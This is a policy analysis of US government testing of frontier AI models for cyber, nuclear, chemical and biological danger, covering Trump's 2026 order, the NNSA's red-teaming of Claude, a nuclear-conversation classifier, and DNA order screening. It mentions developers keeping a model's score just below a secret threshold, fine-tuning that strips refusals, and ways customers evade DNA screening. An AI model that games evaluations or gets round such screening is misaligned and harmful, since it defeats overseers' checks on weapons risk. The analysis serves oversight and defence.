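In section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave three agencies 60 days to set up a system for testing models and working with the models' developers. These were the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Defense Department, which Trump calls the Department of War) and CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, Trump's science adviser and the Commerce Department, which was to act through the director of NIST.

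The system works as follows:

1. The agencies create a classified benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for measuring a model's advanced cyber abilities.
2. They set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.
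4. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Trump ended the section by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

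Biden's memorandum contained no such threshold for cyber ability. His 2023 executive order had a threshold, but it was based on the amount of computing used in training. A company can calculate that figure without testing the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model may be better at hacking than a large one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a benchmark of dangerous ability is a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order.

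The new approach depends heavily on how the agencies design the test. Suppose a model completes a simulated break-in once in every ten attempts. If testers allow only one attempt, it will usually fail. But an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Testers also have to decide which tools the model may use and how much computing power it gets for each attempt. These choices can determine whether a model passes the threshold, and Trump left them to the agencies.

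The order also leaves some doubt about what the NSA's director decides. It first tells the agencies to determine the threshold and to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and then gives "such a determination" to the director. That could refer to setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, takes it to mean both. Senator Ted Budd, in his letter about CAISI's halted reports, took the director's power to include the sharing of assessments, with the agencies together setting the threshold (Budd). On any of these readings, the NSA has the decisive role. The director must consult others about a determination, but not Commerce, even though Commerce helps design the process.

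Under the order, the government would get access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. Selected companies and infrastructure operators would therefore see the model after the government but before everyone else. Trump set no minimum period, so a developer that provided access for two days would still be within the terms of the order.

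Trump's interest in early access was partly defensive, because a model that could help a thief find a flaw in a bank's software could also help the bank find it. The order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to look for such flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. The Treasury probably received this role because it is responsible for the financial system. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defense tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

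Trump's agencies share their assessments only as they see fit, and unlike Biden, he did not tell them to recommend remedies. They may recommend them anyway, since they would work with the developer for up to a month. But the written instructions focus more on controlling who gets a dangerous model than on making it safer.

### Is the program really voluntary?

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a company can refuse to give the NSA access but can't stop the agency from labeling its model a covered frontier model on the basis of a secret benchmark.

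His point applies mainly to models already on sale. The NSA can test a product that anyone can buy, but it would normally need the developer's help to test one still in development. The label has few direct consequences for a developer that doesn't take part, since Trump attached no penalty to it. The label could still matter if officials used it to justify action under another legal power.

Lawyers noticed this possibility early. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but backed by considerable institutions, and the title refers to the order's "mandatory implications". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A Just Security article was more skeptical, arguing that Trump could not lawfully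 have created a compulsory licensing system without support from a statute. It says he cited no statute that would allow one, which would mean the clause against licensing gave up a power he didn't have.

Events over the next few weeks made the program look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*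 (2026).

Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, called the program "voluntary" in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the order a de facto system of preapproval. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warned developers that the government could suspend their main products with little notice, under unpublished criteria.

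These events are good evidence that the government can delay a model's release, but weaker evidence about the testing program. Commerce used export controls, a separate power that Trump did not invoke in the order. Both cases also occurred before the agencies had finished working out how developers would take part. Even the Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

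Still, a developer deciding whether to cooperate with the NSA knows what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI accepted a request to limit its release two weeks after Commerce took Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI may have agreed with the government's concerns, but it also had an obvious reason to avoid a confrontation.

### The framework nobody outside can read

Trump had asked for a written framework explaining to developers how the voluntary program worked. On 3 August a White House official said it was finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of an insider leaking or stealing a model during the government's review. Axios expected the framework to cover these and to settle which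 trusted partners would get early access.

The next day, officials went through the framework in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. She wrote that it was unclear whether the text was final. The White House had no plan to publish it, and companies that were not invited did not know what was in it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, which matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute also tests American models.

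The White House made a large exception to the voluntary testing by leaving out open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Developers of open-weight models publish the trained models themselves, so anyone can download them, run them privately and remove their safeguards. Nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be good at hacking, which makes testing before release especially valuable. The exception fits another of the administration's aims. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants people around the world to adopt American open-source AI, and a month's wait might make it less competitive with Chinese models. The NSA can test an open-weight model without permission once it is released, but attackers can download it at the same time.

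*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

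There appears to be no public list of participants, and no official account of a model going through the whole process. Some testing with the government had begun before the framework was ready. Google said in July that it had given officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. Later in the year the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office worked with AI companies on discoveries the companies had disclosed, which affected the security of some of the cryptography now in use. Cryptography here means the mathematical methods that keep messages and payments secret. The agencies concluded in a joint statement on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). That account shows agencies and developers assessing a cyber danger together, but gives no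 sign that they used the June framework.

The program is separate from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Under the accord, the companies monitor their own models for cyber and other dangers and submit to outside audits, as explained in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Unlike the June framework, the accord has public signatories and dates. However, the companies choose their own auditors under the accord, while an intelligence agency makes the assessment in the June program.

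### Checking a secret test

Forlini quotes Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy and voluntary compliance are worse together than either is alone. If the rules were compulsory, the public would at least know that every developer had to follow them, and if they were public, outsiders could ask a company whether it had followed them and draw conclusions from a refusal. Outsiders now can't tell whether a developer took part, what the NSA found, or whether anyone acted on the result.

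The government helps decide who gets valuable early access to powerful models, and secrecy also makes favoritism in those decisions harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagined officials giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be difficult to find out under the present arrangements. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that, judging by what has leaked, the framework doesn't seem to address many core AI safety concerns.

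Officials have offered little public defense. The White House official who spoke to Axios said only that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A better argument is that publishing the tests would help attackers. The tasks may include flaws that nobody has fixed, or methods that the NSA learned by spying on other governments. Publication could teach hackers those methods and warn the governments that the NSA knows about them. It would also spoil the benchmark, because future models might train on the answers.

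This is a convincing reason to keep the tasks secret, but a weaker one for keeping the threshold secret. Knowing that a model had to solve, say, 40 of 100 hidden tasks to qualify would not help a hacker break into anything. A list of the models above the threshold might tell him which ones were worth stealing, but developers' own announcements, such as Anthropic's about Mythos' hacking ability, already give him a good idea of that. A developer that knew the threshold could keep a model's score just below it. But Trump allowed the agencies to share assessments with developers, so some of the companies with a motive to do this may learn the threshold even if it isn't published.

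The argument hardly applies to the framework. Trump classified the benchmark but not the framework, and rules on how to submit a model or protect a company's trade secrets would do little to help an attacker. Some details of how the government stores models might deserve protection, but officials could remove those and publish the rest.

The government could also have a secret test checked without publishing it. Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would bring in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work mainly for the government and already have cleared staff and secure facilities. They would assess the benchmark and the evidence about a model, while government agencies would keep the final decision. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers, but they are less independent of the NSA because they already work under contracts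 with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An outside review would also take time, and the government has a model for 30 days at most.

Liu's other proposal, that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, would be easier to carry out. A hospital or power company could then see how to qualify for early access, and challenge a decision that seemed to depend on political connections.

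## Testing for nuclear and radiological danger

Biden gave the Department of Energy the job of testing AI models for nuclear danger because of secret weapons information, which a special law protects. The department's nuclear arm, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), was already testing Anthropic's models when he issued the memorandum, and it kept working with the company under Trump. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a tool, built with the NNSA's help, for spotting dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons.

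### Secrets protected by statute

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or about producing the material for them, is restricted data from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the Act can bind a private person who works out such information from public sources, but it clearly binds federal employees.

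An AI model could produce restricted data that nobody gave it. If a chatbot combined published physics into a correct but unpublished detail of a bomb, its answer might be restricted data, and so might a tester's note confirming it. Biden's memorandum, as copied by AGORA, allowed for this by requiring the department to state in its yearly assessment for the president whether any corrections were needed, including any to prevent the unauthorized disclosure of restricted data.

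Commerce could have obtained clearances for some of its own staff, but they would still have needed the Department of Energy's data, secure computers and weapons scientists.

The case for secrecy is weaker for radiological weapons, which don't depend on the design secrets of a nuclear bomb. Biden assigned both dangers to the NNSA but excluded only nuclear risk from the AI Safety Institute's unclassified tests. The institute could therefore have looked at radiological danger under its authority to cover "other risks as appropriate".

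### What the NNSA had to build

Biden gave the department 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to seek to develop a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of nuclear and radiological risks. It was to work closely with the institute and the National Security Agency. The task had four main parts:

- facilities for classified and unclassified tests, able to use restricted data and secret information about threats;
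- automated evaluations, which the department would update regularly;
- an interface through which human testers could red-team a model;
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely.

Automated evaluations can run the same large set of questions on every new model and score the answers, which saves time and makes results comparable. Weapons scientists can test a model in other ways, such as following up a partly correct answer or splitting a forbidden question into several that look harmless.

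The transfer arrangements matter because a tester can't type a classified question into an ordinary commercial chatbot, which would send it to the company's servers. Instead, a commercial developer has to give the government its model, which competitors and foreign spies would like to steal, so the two sides must agree on who may handle it and what happens to it afterwards. Biden wanted the arrangements to cover the government's own models and open-weight models too.

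The department had to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model's nuclear and radiological knowledge and abilities by 22 April 2025, and within 30 days of the NNSA receiving the model at a suitable level of classification. This was more than Biden asked of the National Security Agency, which only had to become able to run cyber tests. But the NNSA could receive a model after its public release, and Biden did not require any developer to supply one.

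He wanted models tested without significant modification and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve their performance. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, selected set of data. It can remove a model's refusals. It can also improve the model's knowledge of a subject, and a test of the unmodified version would miss that improvement. Testing a model fine-tuned on restricted data would show the most about what a hostile government could achieve, but the NNSA would probably have to treat the altered model as classified.

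### CAISI's lead in the Plan

The AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, lead evaluations of frontier models in collaboration with "other agencies with relevant expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks", according to AGORA's copy. Read literally, this recommendation reversed Biden's decision not to have Commerce lead on nuclear risk.

Trump's advisers were probably only being brief. Biden's instruction to the Department of Energy was still in force, and a recommendation could not have changed the Atomic Energy Act. Lutnick had also left nuclear weapons out of the risks he told CAISI to concentrate on. The advisers named the Department of Energy among the agencies that should recruit AI researchers so that the government could "continue to offer cutting-edge evaluations".

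The wording could still have practical effects. If CAISI leads, it can negotiate with the developer and combine the results of all the tests, while the NNSA runs the nuclear part. A developer might prefer to deal with one office. But CAISI might then decide which models the NNSA sees first, or whether a nuclear test is worth the delay. Biden had given the NNSA its own task and deadline, which it could meet without waiting for Commerce.

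Anthropic's announcement of its tool, a month after the Plan, suggests that little changed at first. Anthropic described a direct partnership with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and did not mention CAISI.

### Claude in a top secret environment

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, six months before Biden issued the memorandum. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts were red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether someone could use it to help develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services.

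The pilot program was due to run through February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Biden's deadline for the testing capability fell in the same month, so by then the NNSA already had some practice moving a commercial model into a secure facility and having it tested there. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive Trump's return to office. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations, so this partnership did survive.

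Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings. There appears to be no public account of the NNSA's automated evaluations, any test after fine-tuning, or how long it took to evaluate a model. The department may have met all of Biden's deadlines, but the published evidence shows only that human testers worked on Claude in a secure environment for about a year.

It is also unclear whether those tests used restricted data. Restricted data has its own rules, so a top secret system is not automatically allowed to hold it. An NNSA spokesperson later described another cloud system as the first with agency-wide authorization to process such data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The earlier tests may have had narrower permission, used equipment outside the cloud, or relied on what cleared experts already knew.

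### The nuclear classifier

After about a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic started developing safeguards together, which puts the start of this work around the spring of 2025, early in Trump's second term. They built a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. Anthropic compared it to a spam filter that looks for dangerous nuclear conversations instead of junk mail. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported on the classifier on 21 August.

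They had to build it without sharing everything they knew. The NNSA could not give Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They proceeded as follows:

1. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that it could share with Anthropic.
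2. Anthropic used the list to make the classifier.
3. Using examples from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. The total was more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's verdicts matched the correct labels.
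5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and they repeated the cycle.

In a preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, it classified 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly.

These figures also imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2). There were no false alarms, so every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. These misses made up 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts. If the test used 300 prompts, about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of benign prompts would have about a 9 percent chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.97<sup>80</sup>).

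Small error rates matter because very few real users are trying to build a nuclear weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The real false alarm rate is probably much lower, since most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear technology, but a test in which nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning can't show how much lower.

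Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier as an experimental safeguard on some of Claude's conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about that news. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, because the red-teamers had not written their prompts to suit the classifier. But their prompts were deliberately concerning, whereas someone planning a real weapon might hide their purpose or spread the questions over many conversations. Anthropic said the classifier performed well in use but published no rates of detection or false alarms for real conversations.

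The classifier shows how classified testing can lead to a practical safeguard. Anthropic could act on the list of warning signs without learning which of Claude's answers had worried the NNSA, or why. But a classifier cannot replace the NNSA's evaluations, because it does not measure what a model knows, and a thief could run a stolen model without it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (AP, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The two sides disagreed about how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use it for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that agencies had six months to phase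 the technology out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

Testing is an unusual use of a model, because the tester is looking for danger rather than relying on the model to do a job. CAISI apparently tested an Anthropic model in June, so Trump's order did not end all government testing of the company's products. In NSPM-11, the new memorandum the White House published that month, Trump told national security agencies to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against his AI policies. But he allowed waivers of up to a year, and mentioned "test and evaluation arrangements" as a possible reason for one. The NNSA may therefore have had a way to continue testing, but whether it did is not publicly known.

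Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, has sections on chemical, biological and cyber tests, but its table of contents lists none on nuclear danger. This is only weak evidence, because the NNSA may have stopped testing, it may not have tested this model, or its results may be secret.

### Other developers and the Genesis Mission

Anthropic planned to share its approach to the classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The forum has a group working on AI and nuclear risks. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that it releases material on these risks only after careful expert review, because publication could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. Other companies may have worked with the NNSA without announcing it.

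CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI make it easier to arrange nuclear-risk tests of those companies' models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, but neither article says whether any of them covered nuclear danger or involved the NNSA.

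The Department of Energy has been more open about using AI than about testing it. Its Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific discovery with the help of private companies. Anthropic described its partnership with the department under the program as a way to use Claude in research, including on nuclear technology. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, said his job was "to run the dark side of that", meaning to protect the agency's assets while keeping up with industry's best tools.

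The NNSA's newly authorized cloud system, set up with Amazon Web Services, will support the Genesis Mission and process restricted data. Testing models against nuclear secrets would require a system much like this one. The NNSA could use it for that, but FedScoop does not report that it has.

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum in June 2026, ending its published instruction to test AI for nuclear and radiological danger. In NSPM-11, he told the Department of Energy to apply AI to national security missions through the Genesis Mission and to form partnerships that help companies protect their most advanced AI technology. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, but Trump presented them as a way to secure the technology rather than to test whether a model could help build a bomb. He also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain a replacement for Biden's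 nuclear task.

The Department of Energy can keep testing without a presidential memorandum because its responsibility for nuclear weapons comes from statute. But it no longer has a published duty to evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it.

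## Testing for chemical and biological danger, and screening DNA orders

Biden's memorandum contains more tasks on chemical and biological weapons than on any other danger, and Trump's advisers adopted only some of them. The AI Action Plan kept evaluations of AI models but omitted the roadmap and pilot project that Biden had wanted to use to begin classified testing. The Plan went further than the memorandum on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Trump's officials turned the Plan's recommendation on screening into a detailed policy in November 2026, 15 months after a deadline that Trump had set.

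### Biden's tasks and their counterparts in the Plan

The tasks below come from AGORA's copy of section 3.3 of the memorandum, and the right-hand column comes from its copy of the Plan. Counted from 24 October 2024, every deadline fell after Trump took office.

| Task in the memorandum | Deadline | Counterpart in the Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests of at least two frontier models, covering biological and chemical weapons among other dangers | 22 April 2025 | Evaluations led by CAISI, with no number or date |
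| Guidance for developers on measuring these abilities | 22 April 2025 | None for developers; guidelines for agencies that test AI systems for their own purposes |
| Voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models and data | 22 April 2025 | None |
| Roadmap for classified tests | 22 May 2025 | None |
| Tools for screening computational research, DNA orders and automated laboratories | 21 June 2025 | A general call for better screening tools |
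| Department of Energy pilot project for classified tests | 21 July 2025 | None |
| Guidance on computational research in biology and chemistry | 17 April 2026 | None |

The unclassified tests had the best start because the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. The AI Action Plan also gives biology some emphasis of its own by repeating its recommendation on building and updating evaluations, word for word, in a separate passage on biosecurity.

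Biden wanted the institute to tell developers how to measure a model's ability to help with these weapons, which is harder than asking it exam questions. AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But a beginner also needs practical skill and must notice when a step has gone wrong. SecureBio and RAND, two research organizations, analyzed transcripts from a 2025 study in which novices did laboratory work with help from AI models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator who relied on written questions alone could have overestimated how much the 2025 models would help a beginner.

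Biden gave the departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the institute 210 days to write a roadmap for future classified tests, covering their scope, scale and priority. The three bodies also had to propose safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for the development of an offensive weapon.

This problem is more serious in biology and chemistry than in nuclear testing. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, but it has renounced biological and chemical ones by treaty. If government scientists secretly checked whether an AI model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, another country might reasonably suspect a weapons program. Computer simulations, which Biden's instruction mentions alongside evaluations, could raise the same suspicion.

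Homeland Security was to judge whether proposed tests were feasible, help interpret the results and advise other agencies on remedies. The Department of Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project with the expertise and facilities to run classified tests. That deadline fell two days before the White House published the Plan.

The agencies had to share the roadmap only with the president's national security adviser, and Biden didn't ask for a public report on the pilot, so they could have finished both without outsiders knowing. Biden's instructions remained in force until June 2026, so the Plan's omission of both doesn't show that anyone cancelled them. The two directives that Trump published that month gave no agency a new task on biological testing.

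The Plan covers chemical weapons much less than the memorandum did. The memorandum paired them with biological weapons in almost every task. The Plan includes them in the list of dangers for CAISI and other agencies to evaluate, but most of its other safeguards concern DNA and RNA. Screening DNA orders might stop someone from obtaining the gene for a protein toxin, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a nerve agent, which doesn't require synthetic DNA.

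### Language models and biological models

Many of the dropped tasks concerned biological AI models, which developers train on data such as DNA and protein sequences to predict how a biological molecule will behave or to propose a new one. Melissa Hopkins argues in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security) that these models pose different risks from large language models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

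A language model mainly increases the number of people who could make a biological weapon. It might explain how to produce a known pathogen to someone who could not have worked it out alone, though doctors may already have a vaccine or treatment for it. Some biological models can also increase the maximum harm a weapon could do. In Hopkins's example, such a model could design a new pathogen that spreads more easily, kills more people, or escapes existing vaccines and surveillance. She adds that the distinction is becoming less clear because language models can now operate biological models directly, so a person who doesn't understand the specialized tool could ask a chatbot to use it.

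Hopkins found that the Plan's recommendation for CAISI to lead evaluations is consistent with a similar provision in the memorandum. But both documents use the word "frontier", which may exclude the models that worry her most. The memorandum's definition covers only general-purpose systems, so it excludes a model that works only with DNA. The Plan does not define the term.

Evo 2, which Hopkins described in 2025 as the largest biological model, shows how much the two kinds of model differ in size. It has 40 billion parameters and took about 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations to train. That was about 2% of the general reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, but more than 22 times the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2's developers released it in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order.

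Several tasks in Biden's memorandum covered biological models, though it set no new threshold for them. The National Science Foundation was to bring universities and scientific publishers together to agree on standards for publishing models and data that someone could misuse. Federal agencies that built their own biological or chemical models for public use were to follow the institute's safety guidance where feasible. The Plan omits these tasks, so its approach to AI risk in biology depends mostly on testing general-purpose models and screening DNA orders.

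Hopkins wants CAISI to choose which biological models to evaluate and then approach their developers. CAISI would consider a model's training data, its computing power, and how easily it works with other systems. She thinks very few models would currently qualify. She also recommends that CAISI concentrate on abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because dozens of evaluations would cost too much and leading companies already run many of their own. This is sensible given CAISI's small budget, but it would mean less attention to toxins and to pathogens that don't spread between people, which could still kill many.

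The Plan also promotes some activities that Biden wanted screened. A cloud lab is an automated laboratory where customers run experiments remotely, and a biofoundry is a facility that designs and builds biological systems on a large scale. Biden told agencies to support efforts to screen complete orders or data streams from both. The Plan recommends investing in automated cloud labs, including for biology, but that passage does not mention screening their customers. Hopkins supports the labs' scientific purpose but notes that they reduce the skill an experimenter needs. She recommends checking customers and samples and recording every experiment.

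The Action Plan has a similar tension over data. It calls for federally funded researchers to disclose more of the data they use with AI, and for the creation of large biological datasets to train future models. It exempts sensitive data from disclosure and recommends secure computing facilities for restricted federal data. But researchers still have to decide what is sensitive, and Biden's publication standards could have helped them.

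### Computational research and the May 2025 order

Under Biden's last biological deadline, White House officials had 540 days to issue guidance on promoting the benefits and reducing the risks of *in silico* research, meaning research done entirely on computers. They were to draw on a 2024 policy for research that could produce more dangerous pathogens.

Trump had meanwhile started replacing the government's rules on such research. On 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, at least until officials finished a new policy. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it also ordered new grant conditions under which violators could lose eligibility for federal funding for up to five years. Its section on DNA orders had a separate timetable.

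The White House approved the new research policy on 20 July 2026. It replaced the 2024 policy that Biden had wanted his guidance to draw on, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the federal health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR). Biden's deadline had passed more than three months before the approval, and Trump had rescinded the memorandum six weeks before it.

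Officials wrote the July policy to carry out the May 2025 order, as NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains. It covers some of the same subject as the guidance Biden requested but is not that guidance. The policy allows federally funded scientists to design new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". Its restrictions apply once a research proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computational work. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

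This clear boundary spares many harmless computer projects a lengthy review. However, a scientist could publish a dangerous design as a file, and someone who receives no federal money could then try to make it. The July policy's funding conditions would not apply to that person. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), the policy's text, acknowledges that stopping dangerous research by every American organization would require legislation. An interagency group will consider how to manage the risks of privately funded work.

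DNA screening works at the same boundary, since it concerns the moment when someone tries to turn a digital sequence into a molecule.

### How a supplier screens an order

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a supplier as a text file and receive the molecule by mail. They can also make shorter pieces with a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that builds DNA. In 2002 scientists synthesized poliovirus chemically, which made it obvious that DNA synthesis could be misused. Private organizations then developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

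ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a researcher who wants to make a protein from the smallpox virus. The virus's genetic sequence is public, so the researcher can copy the relevant part and order it. A careful supplier would handle the order roughly as follows:

1. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It finds a match with smallpox and flags the order.
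2. The supplier checks the customer's identity and institution, and asks what the DNA is for. A known vaccine researcher should be able to give a convincing answer. Someone using a false university address probably could not.
3. The supplier fills, delays or rejects the order. It keeps a record and reports the customer to the authorities if the order still looks suspicious.

Checks may also be necessary after delivery, because a legitimate customer can pass the DNA to someone else. Federal guidance recommends that customers verify each new recipient of a sequence of concern (one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin) and record the transfer (ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*).

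Software can recognize quite short pieces of DNA. DNA has four chemical letters, so there are 4<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible sequences of 50 letters. If the letters were random, a given sequence of that length would have about one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of exactly matching something in a database a billion letters long. In practice, false alarms occur mostly because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones. The virus used in smallpox vaccines, for example, is closely related to the smallpox virus. Software that looks only for exact matches would avoid some of these alarms, but a malicious customer could evade it by changing a few letters.

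AI makes DNA orders harder to screen. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that an AI model may redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles a known pathogen but keeps its dangerous function. Comparing an order with a database is then less reliable, so the screening software has to predict what the sequence would do. That prediction is less certain than a match, so suppliers may have to investigate more harmless orders.

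A customer can also split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, so that each sees only a harmless-looking fragment. The Plan recommended that the White House science office bring government and industry together to share data on potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Hopkins sees this as a response to split orders, which Biden's 2024 rules had not fully addressed. She suggests that an independent organization run a shared database, so that suppliers can detect a pattern without seeing one another's orders. Suppliers would have to submit more than the orders they had flagged, because the fragments may look harmless until they are combined.

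### From the 2024 framework to the November 2026 policy

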